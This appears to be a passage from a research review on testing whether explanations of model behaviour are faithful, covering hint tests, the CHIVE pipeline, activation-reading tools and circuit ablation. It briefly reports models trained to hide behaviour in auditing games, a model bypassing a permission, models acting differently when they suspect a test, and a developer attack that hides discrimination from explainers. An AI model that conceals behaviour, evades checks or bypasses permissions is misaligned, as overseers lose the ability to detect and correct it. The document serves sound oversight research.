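An explainer that always blames the cue gets a specificity of 0, and so a G-mean of 0.

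*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. It samples many explanations for each question and measures how often at least one of them mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the rate for Gemma 3 4B reached almost 90% with 16 samples. For two other kinds of hint, extra samples made little difference. The objection is only partly convincing, because even a rare mention becomes likely over many attempts. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time, but someone who read only one would miss the hint 87% of the time.

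### When models stop following hints

A hint test uses only one known edit, removing the cue, so an explanation can be wrong about everything else in the prompt and still pass. The test also gives no result unless the model follows the cue. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this the vanishing signal problem: tests that depend on a model's weaknesses stop working as models improve.

Suppose a tester asks 2,000 questions and the explanations acknowledge a quarter of the cues that changed an answer. If the cues change 35% of the answers, the tester has 700 cases and can estimate the acknowledgment rate to within about 3 percentage points. If they change 2%, the tester has 40 cases and a margin of error of about 13 points. Those 40 may also be unusual questions, where the model was very unsure of the answer.

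Anthropic faced a version of this problem in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report published with that model, states that Anthropic lacked good methods for deciding how far to trust a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. Newer Claude models still follow some wrong hints, though less often than older ones did. In Hase and Potts's experiments, one set of six cues changed 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers and another set changed 16%, so how often hints change answers depends on the cue as well as the model.

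Testers can recover some cases by relaxing the design, but this weakens the test. Qwen3.5-397B so rarely gave a consistently wrong answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, that Karvonen and colleagues let their cues point to correct answers too. It is then harder to tell whether the model followed the cue or knew the answer, and someone who knows the subject can guess which cues made no difference.

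### Searching for causes in real prompts

Instead of planting a cause, CHIVE, the pipeline built by Karvonen and colleagues, looks for causes in prompts that people actually wrote. It has four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behavior in a single response.
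3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways. After each edit, the model answers another 30 times, and the pipeline measures how much the rate of the behavior changed.
4. A judge model scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the pipeline discards investigations with low scores.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained an animation script that contained a function, randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the values 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made it in 1 of 30.

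The pipeline turns experiments, such as the other edits in this investigation, into test items. Each item is a claim that a certain edit changes the rate of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they drop everything in between.

| Edit | Responses with the mistake | Change (points) | Claim |
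|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | | |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | 83 | true |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% | 67 | true |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% | 43 | dropped |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% | 30 | dropped |
| Add a comment explaining what they do | 73% | 13 | false |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | 7 | false |

Dropping edits with moderate effects makes the labels more reliable, because with 30 responses before and after an edit, chance alone can shift a rate near 50% by up to about 25 points. But dropping them also removes real causes of moderate strength, such as the names "upper" and "lower". The effect of these names suggests that any pair of names for limits can mislead Gemma to some degree.

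Opus selects up to two true and two false claims from each investigation. The false ones are hard to dismiss because the investigator considered each of those edits promising enough to try. Three filters then remove claims that nobody could reasonably predict. The first drops behaviors without a concrete mechanism, such as a story's hero changing from "Sarah" to "Anna" after small changes in wording. The second drops edits whose effect did not recur when an agent repeated them, and the third drops edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, the filters and a step that balances true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294.

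### Tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that turn a model's activations into something a person can read:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few active features, each with a short label.

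All three tools had helped in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to hide some behavior and an investigator tries to uncover it. Here, a predictor read the conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also consult one of the tools up to five times. The table gives the AUROC for the Gemma claims. AUROC is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

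| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and with more tool calls. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings but found no improvement.

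Removing all three filters lowered the scores by a few points, but the tools still didn't help, so the filters probably didn't cause that result. However, even the unfiltered claims come from behaviors that occur in at least 30% of responses, and they leave out the moderate effects.

The predictors did use the tools' output. The natural-language autoencoder changed 10% to 16% of Opus's verdicts, mostly toward "this edit has no effect". Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out. In one case, Gemma filled in "xqc" as the name of a Twitch channel, copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect.

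### Why the tools didn't help

Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' output usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. The predictor already had both in the conversation, so the descriptions added little.

This may also explain why the tools succeed in auditing games. For example, when researchers train a model to keep a secret word, an investigator can look for concepts that are active inside the model but absent from the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing stands out. If so, the earlier successes were real, but they came from a kind of test where it helps to spot concepts that are not in the prompt.

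One of the researchers defends a more favorable reading in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the announcement. The researcher accepts that the test was fair and counts against the tools, but argues that they should be most useful where prompt edits can't settle the question. For example, a model may refrain from causing harm because it suspects a test. To check this with edits, a tester would need a version of the scenario that the model believes is real, which is hard to make when the scenario involves killing someone. CHIVE can't include such cases, because every label comes from an edit that worked or failed.

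These particular tools could also be at fault. Activations might contain the causal link in a form the tools don't reveal, or finding the link might require access to the model's weights. Nobody knows how high a predictor could score by reading alone, since the effects of some edits may be unpredictable until someone runs them.

The result is good evidence that these tools don't help a capable reader predict the effects of prompt edits, but weaker evidence that their descriptions are wrong. In the randomNum case, the natural-language autoencoder described Gemma as probably generating a number between min and max, which fits the mistake well. But an accurate description of the model's state on one prompt isn't enough to predict what the model would do on another.

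Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards include claims from these tools, such as that a model saw its bypass of a permission as legitimate. That claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission had it seen the bypass as illegitimate, which is a prediction about an edited situation. They advise treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive, and propose that system cards report separately what a reader could have learned from the conversation alone.

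*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) later tested activation oracles on tasks closer to this use, such as detecting lies and spotting cheating on coding tasks. The oracles had an average AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.828 for a monitor that read only the conversation. But the monitor was a more capable model, so its higher score doesn't show that the activations were uninformative.

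### Training on hints and training on real prompts

If hint tests measured faithfulness in general, training a model to pass them should improve its explanations elsewhere. Hase and Potts trained models in two separate settings. In the hint setting, the model rewrote its own unfaithful reasoning to state that the hint had influenced it, then learned from the rewrites. The other setting used general questions related to the original ones. The main reported gains were 35 points with hints and 2 points with general questions.

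The first figure, 35, is a gain in G-mean, while the second, 2, is a gain in accuracy. Suppose cues change 35% of answers, specificity stays at 95%, and training raises recall from 20% to 70%. G-mean then rises by 38 points, but accuracy rises by only 17.5. Hase and Potts also filtered out the easier general questions. Comparing 35 with 2 therefore exaggerates the difference, though a large one probably remains.

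Part of the 2-point gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from better reasoning, since an observer who saw only the answers also improved on two of the four datasets. On the other two, the benefit of seeing the reasoning rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points and from 1.5 to 3.0. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between the two settings. Even within the hint setting, G-mean rose only from 53% to 57% for cues against an answer, such as a code comment marking an option as incorrect, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favor of one.

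Training on CHIVE data did transfer to hints. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to answer "yes" or "no" to tens of thousands of claims about their own behavior. They then showed each model a conversation containing a hint and asked whether removing it would change the answer. The table gives accuracy, calculated from the published error rates, on sets where half the correct answers were "yes".

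| Model | Hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50.0% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Cue in an MMLU question | 50.0% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50.0% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Cue in an MMLU question | 59.0% | 72.0% | 79.5% |

Training improved the results, but unevenly. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always output "yes" and Qwen3.5-397B almost always output "no". Afterward, the larger model still rarely output "yes", which limited its accuracy even though it ranked the cases better than before.

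These models learned to predict the effect of an edit that someone else proposed, which is easier than naming the cause unprompted. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write full explanations, with mixed results. When the larger model was asked why it gave its answer, its accuracy about whether the hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. On new CHIVE cases, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they confidently described edits that would not have worked. The untrained models' explanations did not help observers, whereas *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found consistent gains for structured records. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks explain the difference, since *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* examined routine classifications and their own study examined odd behavior on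 open-ended prompts.

Successful prediction also does not show that a model has insight into itself. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on claims about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did, so the training may mainly teach which kinds of edit tend to matter. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, which includes CHIVE-style questions in part of its training, reports conflicting evidence. There, a model far outperformed two larger models trained on the same data about it, with an AUROC of 0.907 against 0.684 and 0.647.

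The training results suggest, but don't establish, that skill learned on a broad set of edits transfers to a narrow set more readily than the reverse. This is plausible because a model can do well on hints by learning to look for suggested answers, which doesn't help it explain the randomNum mistake. The two studies are hard to compare, however, because Hase and Potts used about 1,000 training questions per dataset and rewarded explanations, while Karvonen and colleagues used around 40,000 claims and rewarded yes-or-no predictions. A fair comparison would train the same model on equal numbers of hints and CHIVE claims, in the same format, and test each version on both.

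CHIVE's neighborhood is also narrower than "real prompts" implies. The prompts come from users, but Opus selects which behaviors count as surprising and which edits to try, so a cause can't become a test item unless Opus proposes it.

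## Circuits tested with other activations and other prompts

A circuit is an explanation of an output in terms of parts of the network instead of parts of the prompt. Researchers test it by keeping those parts, ablating the rest (replacing their activations with substitutes), and checking whether the network still produces the same output. The test therefore has two neighborhoods: the prompts on which researchers compare the circuit with the full model, and the activations they substitute outside the circuit.

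Three substitutes are common:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of reference prompts.
- Resample ablation uses the component's activation on one other prompt.

Replacing a component's activation with zeros removes everything the component contributes. Replacing it with its activation on a reference prompt, or with its mean activation over many reference prompts, keeps whatever those prompts have in common with the original. The choice of reference prompts therefore determines which information the ablation removes.

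### The circuit for indirect object identification

The most studied example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model usually continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues, in work published in 2023, attributed this to a circuit of 26 heads, which works roughly as follows:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads, supplied by previous-token heads, register at the second "John" that this name has occurred before.
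2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the text, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.

The circuit also includes negative name movers, which lower the scores of names, and backup name movers, which take over if a tester ablates the main ones.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation. Their reference prompts had the same structure but three different names, as in "Gary and Nora went to the store; Naomi gave a drink to". The averages therefore carry no information about which name occurs twice, but they still carry the information that a name should come next. The score compares logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words:

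logit difference recovered = (circuit's logit for "Mary" − circuit's logit for "John") / (the same difference in the full model) × 100%

If the full model prefers "Mary" by 4 and the circuit prefers it by 3, the score is 75%. Wang and colleagues reported 87%.

### Changing the substituted activations

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined how much of such a score comes from the circuit and how much from the test. They listed six choices a tester makes when ablating, and found that no two of seven earlier studies made all six the same way. They then varied the test of Wang and colleagues' circuit.

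| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate single connections (edges) instead of whole components (nodes) | Substantially higher |
| Resample activations instead of using the mean | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at every position in the text instead of only at specified ones | Lower |
| Use more reference prompts for the mean | Higher with each increase |
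| Test only prompts that begin with the repeated name | Higher than with the other name order |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. A score above 100% means the ablated network favors "Mary" more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when the ablation removes components that suppress "Mary". A negative score means the ablated network favors "John". Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so ablating edges at those positions is the test that best fits their claim. That test gave a median well over 100%.

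The score also depends on how it is averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 0.1 on another, while the circuit does so by 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Miller and colleagues found single-prompt scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

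*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports that the worst scores occurred mostly on prompts where the full model had almost no preference, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts, which makes the extreme scores less alarming. But this doesn't explain why the average changes when a tester uses a different ablation.

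Miller and colleagues explain that movement with a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew, because its designers had compiled it from a program. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries information about positions, which is the same for every input. The correct circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. Three automatic search methods that used resampled activations scored perfectly against the circuit for resample ablation. They had seemed to miss part of the true circuit because researchers had graded them against the circuit for zero ablation.

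A researcher who wants the circuit for indirect object identification to include whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all should replace activations outside the circuit with zeros. Mean activations are the better choice if the researcher takes that for granted and only wants to know how the model picks between two names. The choice of ablation is part of the claim about the circuit, so a score is hard to interpret if the ablation isn't reported.

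### Prompts that the model gets wrong

An average over prompts can also hide a failure on a rare kind of prompt. GPT-2 small picks the wrong name in about 0.9% of cases, too few to affect the average much. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures separately how often the circuit agrees with the model when the model is right and when it is wrong. Its score also subtracts the score of an empty circuit, so it isn't directly comparable with the 87%.

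| Activations outside the circuit | Score | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resampled | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Constants trained to match the full model's output | 0.906 | 100% | 10.0% |

The circuit reproduces more of GPT-2's errors with resampled activations than with any other ablation, although this is also where it scores worst. Some of these matching errors occur because the circuit is less accurate overall, since it also picks the wrong name in about 9% of the cases that GPT-2 gets right. With mean activations, the circuit scores almost perfectly but usually gives the right name where GPT-2 gives the wrong one, so it explains the model's correct answers but not most of its errors.

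Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing parts of the circuit. Adding 63 more combinations of head and position raised agreement on errors from 14% to 75% in a new set of prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with a matching structure reached at most 41%. Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced this information with what the heads would have received had the object been "snack", the circuit switched back to the right name in 107 of 137 newly reproduced errors. So GPT-2's choice between two names depends partly on what one person gives the other. The reference prompts contain varied objects, so mean ablation averages out most of this influence.

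### Different prompt formats

When researchers repeat the search for a circuit on different prompts, they often find a different circuit.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method works backward from the output, finding which earlier components wrote the information that made each attention head attend where it did. It runs the model once and substitutes no activations, so the results can't be an effect of ablation. For indirect object identification, the circuits fell into distinct clusters. In GPT-2 small the clusters followed the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M they followed smaller differences in wording. The same heads often appeared in several clusters but received different signals in each.

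Wu and colleagues report an even sharper split for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. The researchers argue that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase it in unlimited ways.

Some changes of wording don't have this effect. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that rate text. It compared circuits for different wordings and, as a baseline, circuits for the same wording with different examples. For one task with Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for two wordings of the instruction shared 75% of their edges, while circuits from two halves of the same data shared 65% to 70%. Also renaming the labels of the prompt's fields reduced the overlap to between 39% and 56% in one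 reported case.

Some of the variation also comes from the search method. In *Query Circuits* (2025), a search on one question sometimes failed to find a circuit that reproduced the model's performance on it, while searches on paraphrases of that question succeeded. The paper attributes these failures to noise in the scores that rank the edges. *CircuitSteer* (2026) found that circuits from two random draws of examples shared only 58% to 77% of their edges, although steering the model with either circuit had nearly the same effect.

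### Whether different circuits are one mechanism

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether different circuits do different things. The model's task was to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" it should output "D". They kept the format fixed and varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits. They ablated with resampled activations and compared the circuits' edges and accuracy.

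| Model | Edges shared, same band | Edges shared, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 80% | 76% | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 59% | 56% | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 45% | 43% | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 48% | 47% | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 39% | 37% | 88% | 86% |

Two searches on equally common words produced quite different circuits, and searches on words from different frequency bands produced circuits that differed only slightly more. The circuits also worked nearly as well on other bands. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to match the full circuit almost exactly. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable sets of edges, and that a difference in edges is not evidence of a different mechanism.

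They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers on two rules. Depending on a cue word, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorized table. Circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their edges, while circuits from repeated searches on one rule shared 79%. The edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

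There is strong evidence that the circuits are interchangeable, but weaker evidence for a single mechanism. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates the difference with a toy network. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if an odd number of its components output 1. One component outputs x₂, another outputs x₁, and a third outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ. The remaining components are redundant, and the whole network always outputs x₂. Keeping only the component that outputs x₂ gives the same result, and so does keeping only the other two. These two circuits agree on every input, but they share no components and compute the answer differently.

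Makou and colleagues looked for such differences by swapping internal states. They took the model's state at the end of one prompt, inserted it into a run on another prompt, and checked whether the output became the answer to the first prompt. In the four larger models it did at least 94% of the time, whether or not the prompts came from the same band. But the layers they report are late in the network, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. A state that late may already contain the answer, in which case the swap would transfer the answer no matter how the model had computed it.

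Two other results also limit the conclusion. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits found on common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. The edges outside the core shared by all conditions also helped more on their own band, by two to three percentage points. They regard this advantage as an artifact of resampling because it disappeared under zero ablation. But zero ablation reduced the circuits in the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for any difference to show. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models grew to five to seven points but varied too much to be statistically significant.

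The choice between edges and nodes mattered here as well. Keeping all the outgoing connections of each component in the shared core, instead of only the edges that the search selected, raises the core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. But Miller and colleagues had found higher scores with edges for indirect object identification, so neither option is always more lenient.

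These results don't contradict Franco and colleagues, who studied differences in prompt format rather than word frequency. Wu and colleagues' evidence is mostly low overlap between circuits, which the Pythia experiments show to be weak evidence of separate mechanisms. They also give one functional example, in which a circuit found on one sentence and meant to encourage plural verbs encouraged singular verbs in another. Franco and colleagues' finding that the same heads receive different signals is better evidence, though they didn't test whether a circuit from one cluster works on another. Testing this across prompt formats, as Makou and colleagues did across word frequencies, would help settle the question.

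### Proving that a circuit matches the model

Every test above uses a finite number of prompts and substitutes. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit stays close to the full network throughout a region, much as certification does for rewordings. They define two properties, using f(x) for the network's output, f_C(x | α) for the output of circuit C when the components outside it have activations α, and δ for the tolerance.

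- A circuit is **input-robust** if ‖f_C(z | α) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in a region around the chosen examples, with α fixed.
- A circuit is **patching-robust** if ‖f_C(x | α) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for each chosen example x and every α that the network itself can produce on some input in the region.

The input can vary under the first property, and the substitute can vary under the second. The second property also excludes activations that the network never produces in the region, which may include zeros.

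Verification programs usually check one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the network and the circuit into one:

1. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network.
2. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the missing components of the copy stay at α. For patching robustness, the copy receives x while the full network receives any input z from the region, and the copy's missing components take the values that the full network produces on z.
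3. The program tries to prove that the circuit's output never differs from the network's by more than δ.

To find a circuit, they started with the whole network and removed components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the circuit still passed. They compared circuits that had to pass on sampled inputs with circuits that had to pass the proof. Both searches set the removed components to zero. The four networks process small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and images for steering an aircraft on the ground (TaxiNet).

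| Images | Components, sampled | Components, certified | Sampled circuits that hold over the whole region | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 50 min |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 3 min |

All the certified circuits hold by construction, but they have a few more components and take thousands of times more computing. The percentages for sampled circuits are low partly because the test is strict. A circuit that gives the right class everywhere in the region still fails if its output differs by more than δ at any point, just as one counterexample makes an anchor non-robust.

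In the test of patching robustness, circuits found by patching in zeros held over the whole region in 38% to 58% of cases, and circuits found by patching in means did so in 33% to 63%. Means did better than zeros on two of the four datasets and worse on the other two.

The proofs also help with the search. In the toy network, suppose the current circuit consists of the component that outputs x₂ and two components that both output x₁. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so a search that removes one component at a time stops there, although removing both copies of x₁ together would leave a correct circuit. This happens because adding a component can break a working circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding a component can't do this when the tester requires both kinds of robustness, the region for substitutes includes the region for inputs, and the allowed substitutes include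 any mixture of activations from different inputs. Under these conditions, the one-at-a-time search ends with a circuit that removing any group of components would break.

### Proving that a circuit survives edits to the data

A certificate for one circuit doesn't show that a slightly different set of examples would have led to the same circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this instability with a method that works with any search algorithm:

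1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and run the search on what remains. Repeat this 1,000 times.
2. Include a component if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, and exclude it if the search rejects it in more than that share.
3. Leave out the undecided components too, but without a guarantee.

The guarantee covers up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The probability that a run deletes all r affected examples is pʳ, and in such a run the edits make no difference. They can therefore change a component's share of the runs by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that starts above τ keeps its majority as long as pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ, which gives

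r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The default settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, give r = 1. Raising r to 5 with the same τ requires deleting about 89% of the examples in each run, so larger guarantees need larger datasets.

Anani and colleagues state that the circuit stays unchanged under such edits, but this argument only shows that its components keep a majority. Suppose the search always selects a component unless a particular photograph is in the data. Adding that photograph lowers the component's share of runs from 100% to 60%, because the runs delete the photograph 60% of the time. That is still a majority but is below 95%, so a new search would leave the component undecided.

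The certified circuits were smaller than those from the ordinary search. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, they achieved full accuracy with 13% of the network's edges instead of 30%. For a ResNet tested on ImageNet photographs, the certified circuits reached 95% accuracy using 34% of the network's components, while the ordinary circuits reached 83% using 70%.

High accuracy is poor evidence of faithfulness here, though. The full ResNet classifies only 78% of the ImageNet photographs correctly. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually hard photographs, it gets 7% right and the certified circuits get 94% right, so the circuits must disagree with the model they are supposed to explain on at least 87% of the images. Anani and colleagues also test each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would get a perfect score for crocodiles.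 Stability has the same weakness, since a search that always returned the same components regardless of the data would pass for any number of edits.

The two guarantees complement each other. Hadad and colleagues prove that a given circuit matches the model near the chosen examples, but other examples might have produced another circuit. Anani and colleagues' guarantee covers which components the search selects, but doesn't show that those components reproduce the model's output.

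Neither guarantee extends to a new prompt format, the change that altered language-model circuits most. Rewriting a whole dataset in another format takes one edit per prompt. Small regions around an input's numerical values suit images, but for text they may contain no other sentence. The guarantees are also not yet available for large language models. Hadad and colleagues rely on verification programs that can handle only small networks, and they tested only image models. Anani and colleagues' method needs no such program and should scale further, but the only language model they tested was GPT-2 small.

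## Proposals for a principled neighborhood

Proofs about circuits, like the other tests, start from a set of inputs or edits that a researcher chose. A principled neighborhood would come from something other than the researcher's choice. Researchers have used or proposed six main sources, but most of them determine only part of a neighborhood, which includes both the possible edits and how often each one occurs.

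| Source of the neighborhood | Inputs tested | How often each occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Natural data | Inputs that occur in practice | As often as in practice |
| The task's definition | Variations that experts consider part of the task | Left open |
| An adversary's powers | Everything the adversary could submit | Irrelevant, because the worst case decides |
| The explanation's claimed range | Everything the explanation covers | Left open |
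| The model's beliefs | Inputs the model writes from its explanation | As often as the model writes them |
| The explanation's purpose | Comparisons the user needs | Partly settled by the use |

### Natural data

The best argument for natural data is that people use models on it. It also avoids the out-of-distribution inputs that trouble deletion tests, and it makes cheating harder. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a developer can train a model to discriminate against real people but not on the odd inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so the explanations hide the discrimination. Testing only on realistic inputs would block this attack. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used real neighboring records in most of its datasets and found that explanations helped on average.

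However, natural data can't separate features that always occur together. Suppose a credit model's score is the applicant's income, and income equals spending in every record. An explanation that cites only spending will predict every score correctly. Editing a record to change income but not spending would expose the mistake.

A numerical example with Shapley values shows the same problem. Suppose the applicant's income and spending are both 1, and the average of each is 0. If the tester replaces missing features with values from random records, income gets a value of 1 and spending gets 0. If the tester uses only records that match the features still present, each gets ½, because either feature reveals the other. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a protected characteristic itself, rather than on something correlated with it, needs random replacement, even though it can produce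 unnatural records. Generating realistic edits also requires a second model, which someone has to validate.

### The task and the adversary

Contrast sets base their edits on the definition of the task. Experts know which differences should matter, so they can test exactly those with a few well-chosen edits. The main objection is that models also respond to differences that shouldn't matter. Gemma got the range of a random-number function wrong mainly because of its parameter names, and an expert in the task would have little reason to test the effect of renaming them.

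A security team can instead start from what an attacker can do. A spammer can choose every word of a message but may be unable to change the address of the server that sends it. The team doesn't need to know how often each edit occurs, because an attacker will look for one that works. The robust explanations of La Malfa and colleagues follow this approach. For most users, though, a failure that only a determined attacker would find is a poor guide to ordinary use.

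The adversary may also be the model's developer, as in the attack by Slack and colleagues. Publishing the exact neighborhood in advance would then help the developer evade the test, so an auditor would have to keep some of the edits secret.

### The range that an explanation claims

Some explanations are meant to cover more inputs than others, and it seems fair to test each one only on the inputs it covers. The best support for this proposal comes from the philosophy of science. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) argue that an explanation shows what an outcome depends on, so that people can work out what would have happened if things had been different. To do this, a generalization needs to hold under at least some interventions that change the outcome, and it is deeper if it holds under a wider range. For example, a formula that relates a plant's height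 to its water and fertilizer explains a little, but a theory of the plant's physiology would explain more, because it would still hold where the formula breaks down.

This account excludes explanations that pass only because their neighborhood is tiny, such as "the output is 1" for the model x² near x = 1. An explanation can also fit a scattered set of edits and fail everywhere between them. Hitchcock and Woodward illustrate this with Galileo's law that a body falls h meters in t seconds, where h = 4.9t². Adding (h − 5)(h − 20) to the left side changes nothing for falls of 5 and 20 meters. For a fall of 10 meters, the left side becomes 10 + 5 × (−10) = −40, which is impossible because 4.9t² can't be negative. They therefore suggest requiring an explanation to hold throughout some neighborhood of the actual values.

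They also exclude changes that affect the outcome by another route. If someone damages a plant by watering it with a high-pressure hose, the result doesn't show the effect of the water itself. Black patches on a breast scan may be similar, since they seem to disable the classifier wherever they appear. This is a principled reason to reject some edits, but a tester has to know something about the model to recognize them.

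It is hard to compare a narrow explanation that is true with a broad one that is mostly true. The earlier toy classifier labels a text negative if it contains "not" or "dreadful" but neither "great" nor "superb". Suppose a tester edits "a dreadful film" in 100 ways. Twenty edits replace only "dreadful" with a neutral word, 70 change other words without adding praise, and 10 keep "dreadful" and add "great".

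| Explanation | Texts covered | Correct among those covered | Correct among all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: replacing only "dreadful" with a neutral word makes the output positive | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Broad: the output is negative exactly when the text contains "not" or "dreadful" | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Broad with a limit: the same, but only for texts without "great" or "superb" | 90 | 100% | 90 |

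If the tester scores each explanation only on the texts it covers, the narrow explanation beats the broad one, even though the broad one gives correct predictions for 70 more texts. The strongest objection to the proposal is that anyone can improve an explanation's score by making it cover less. Precision could be raised the same way in tests that discard the questions an explanation doesn't answer.

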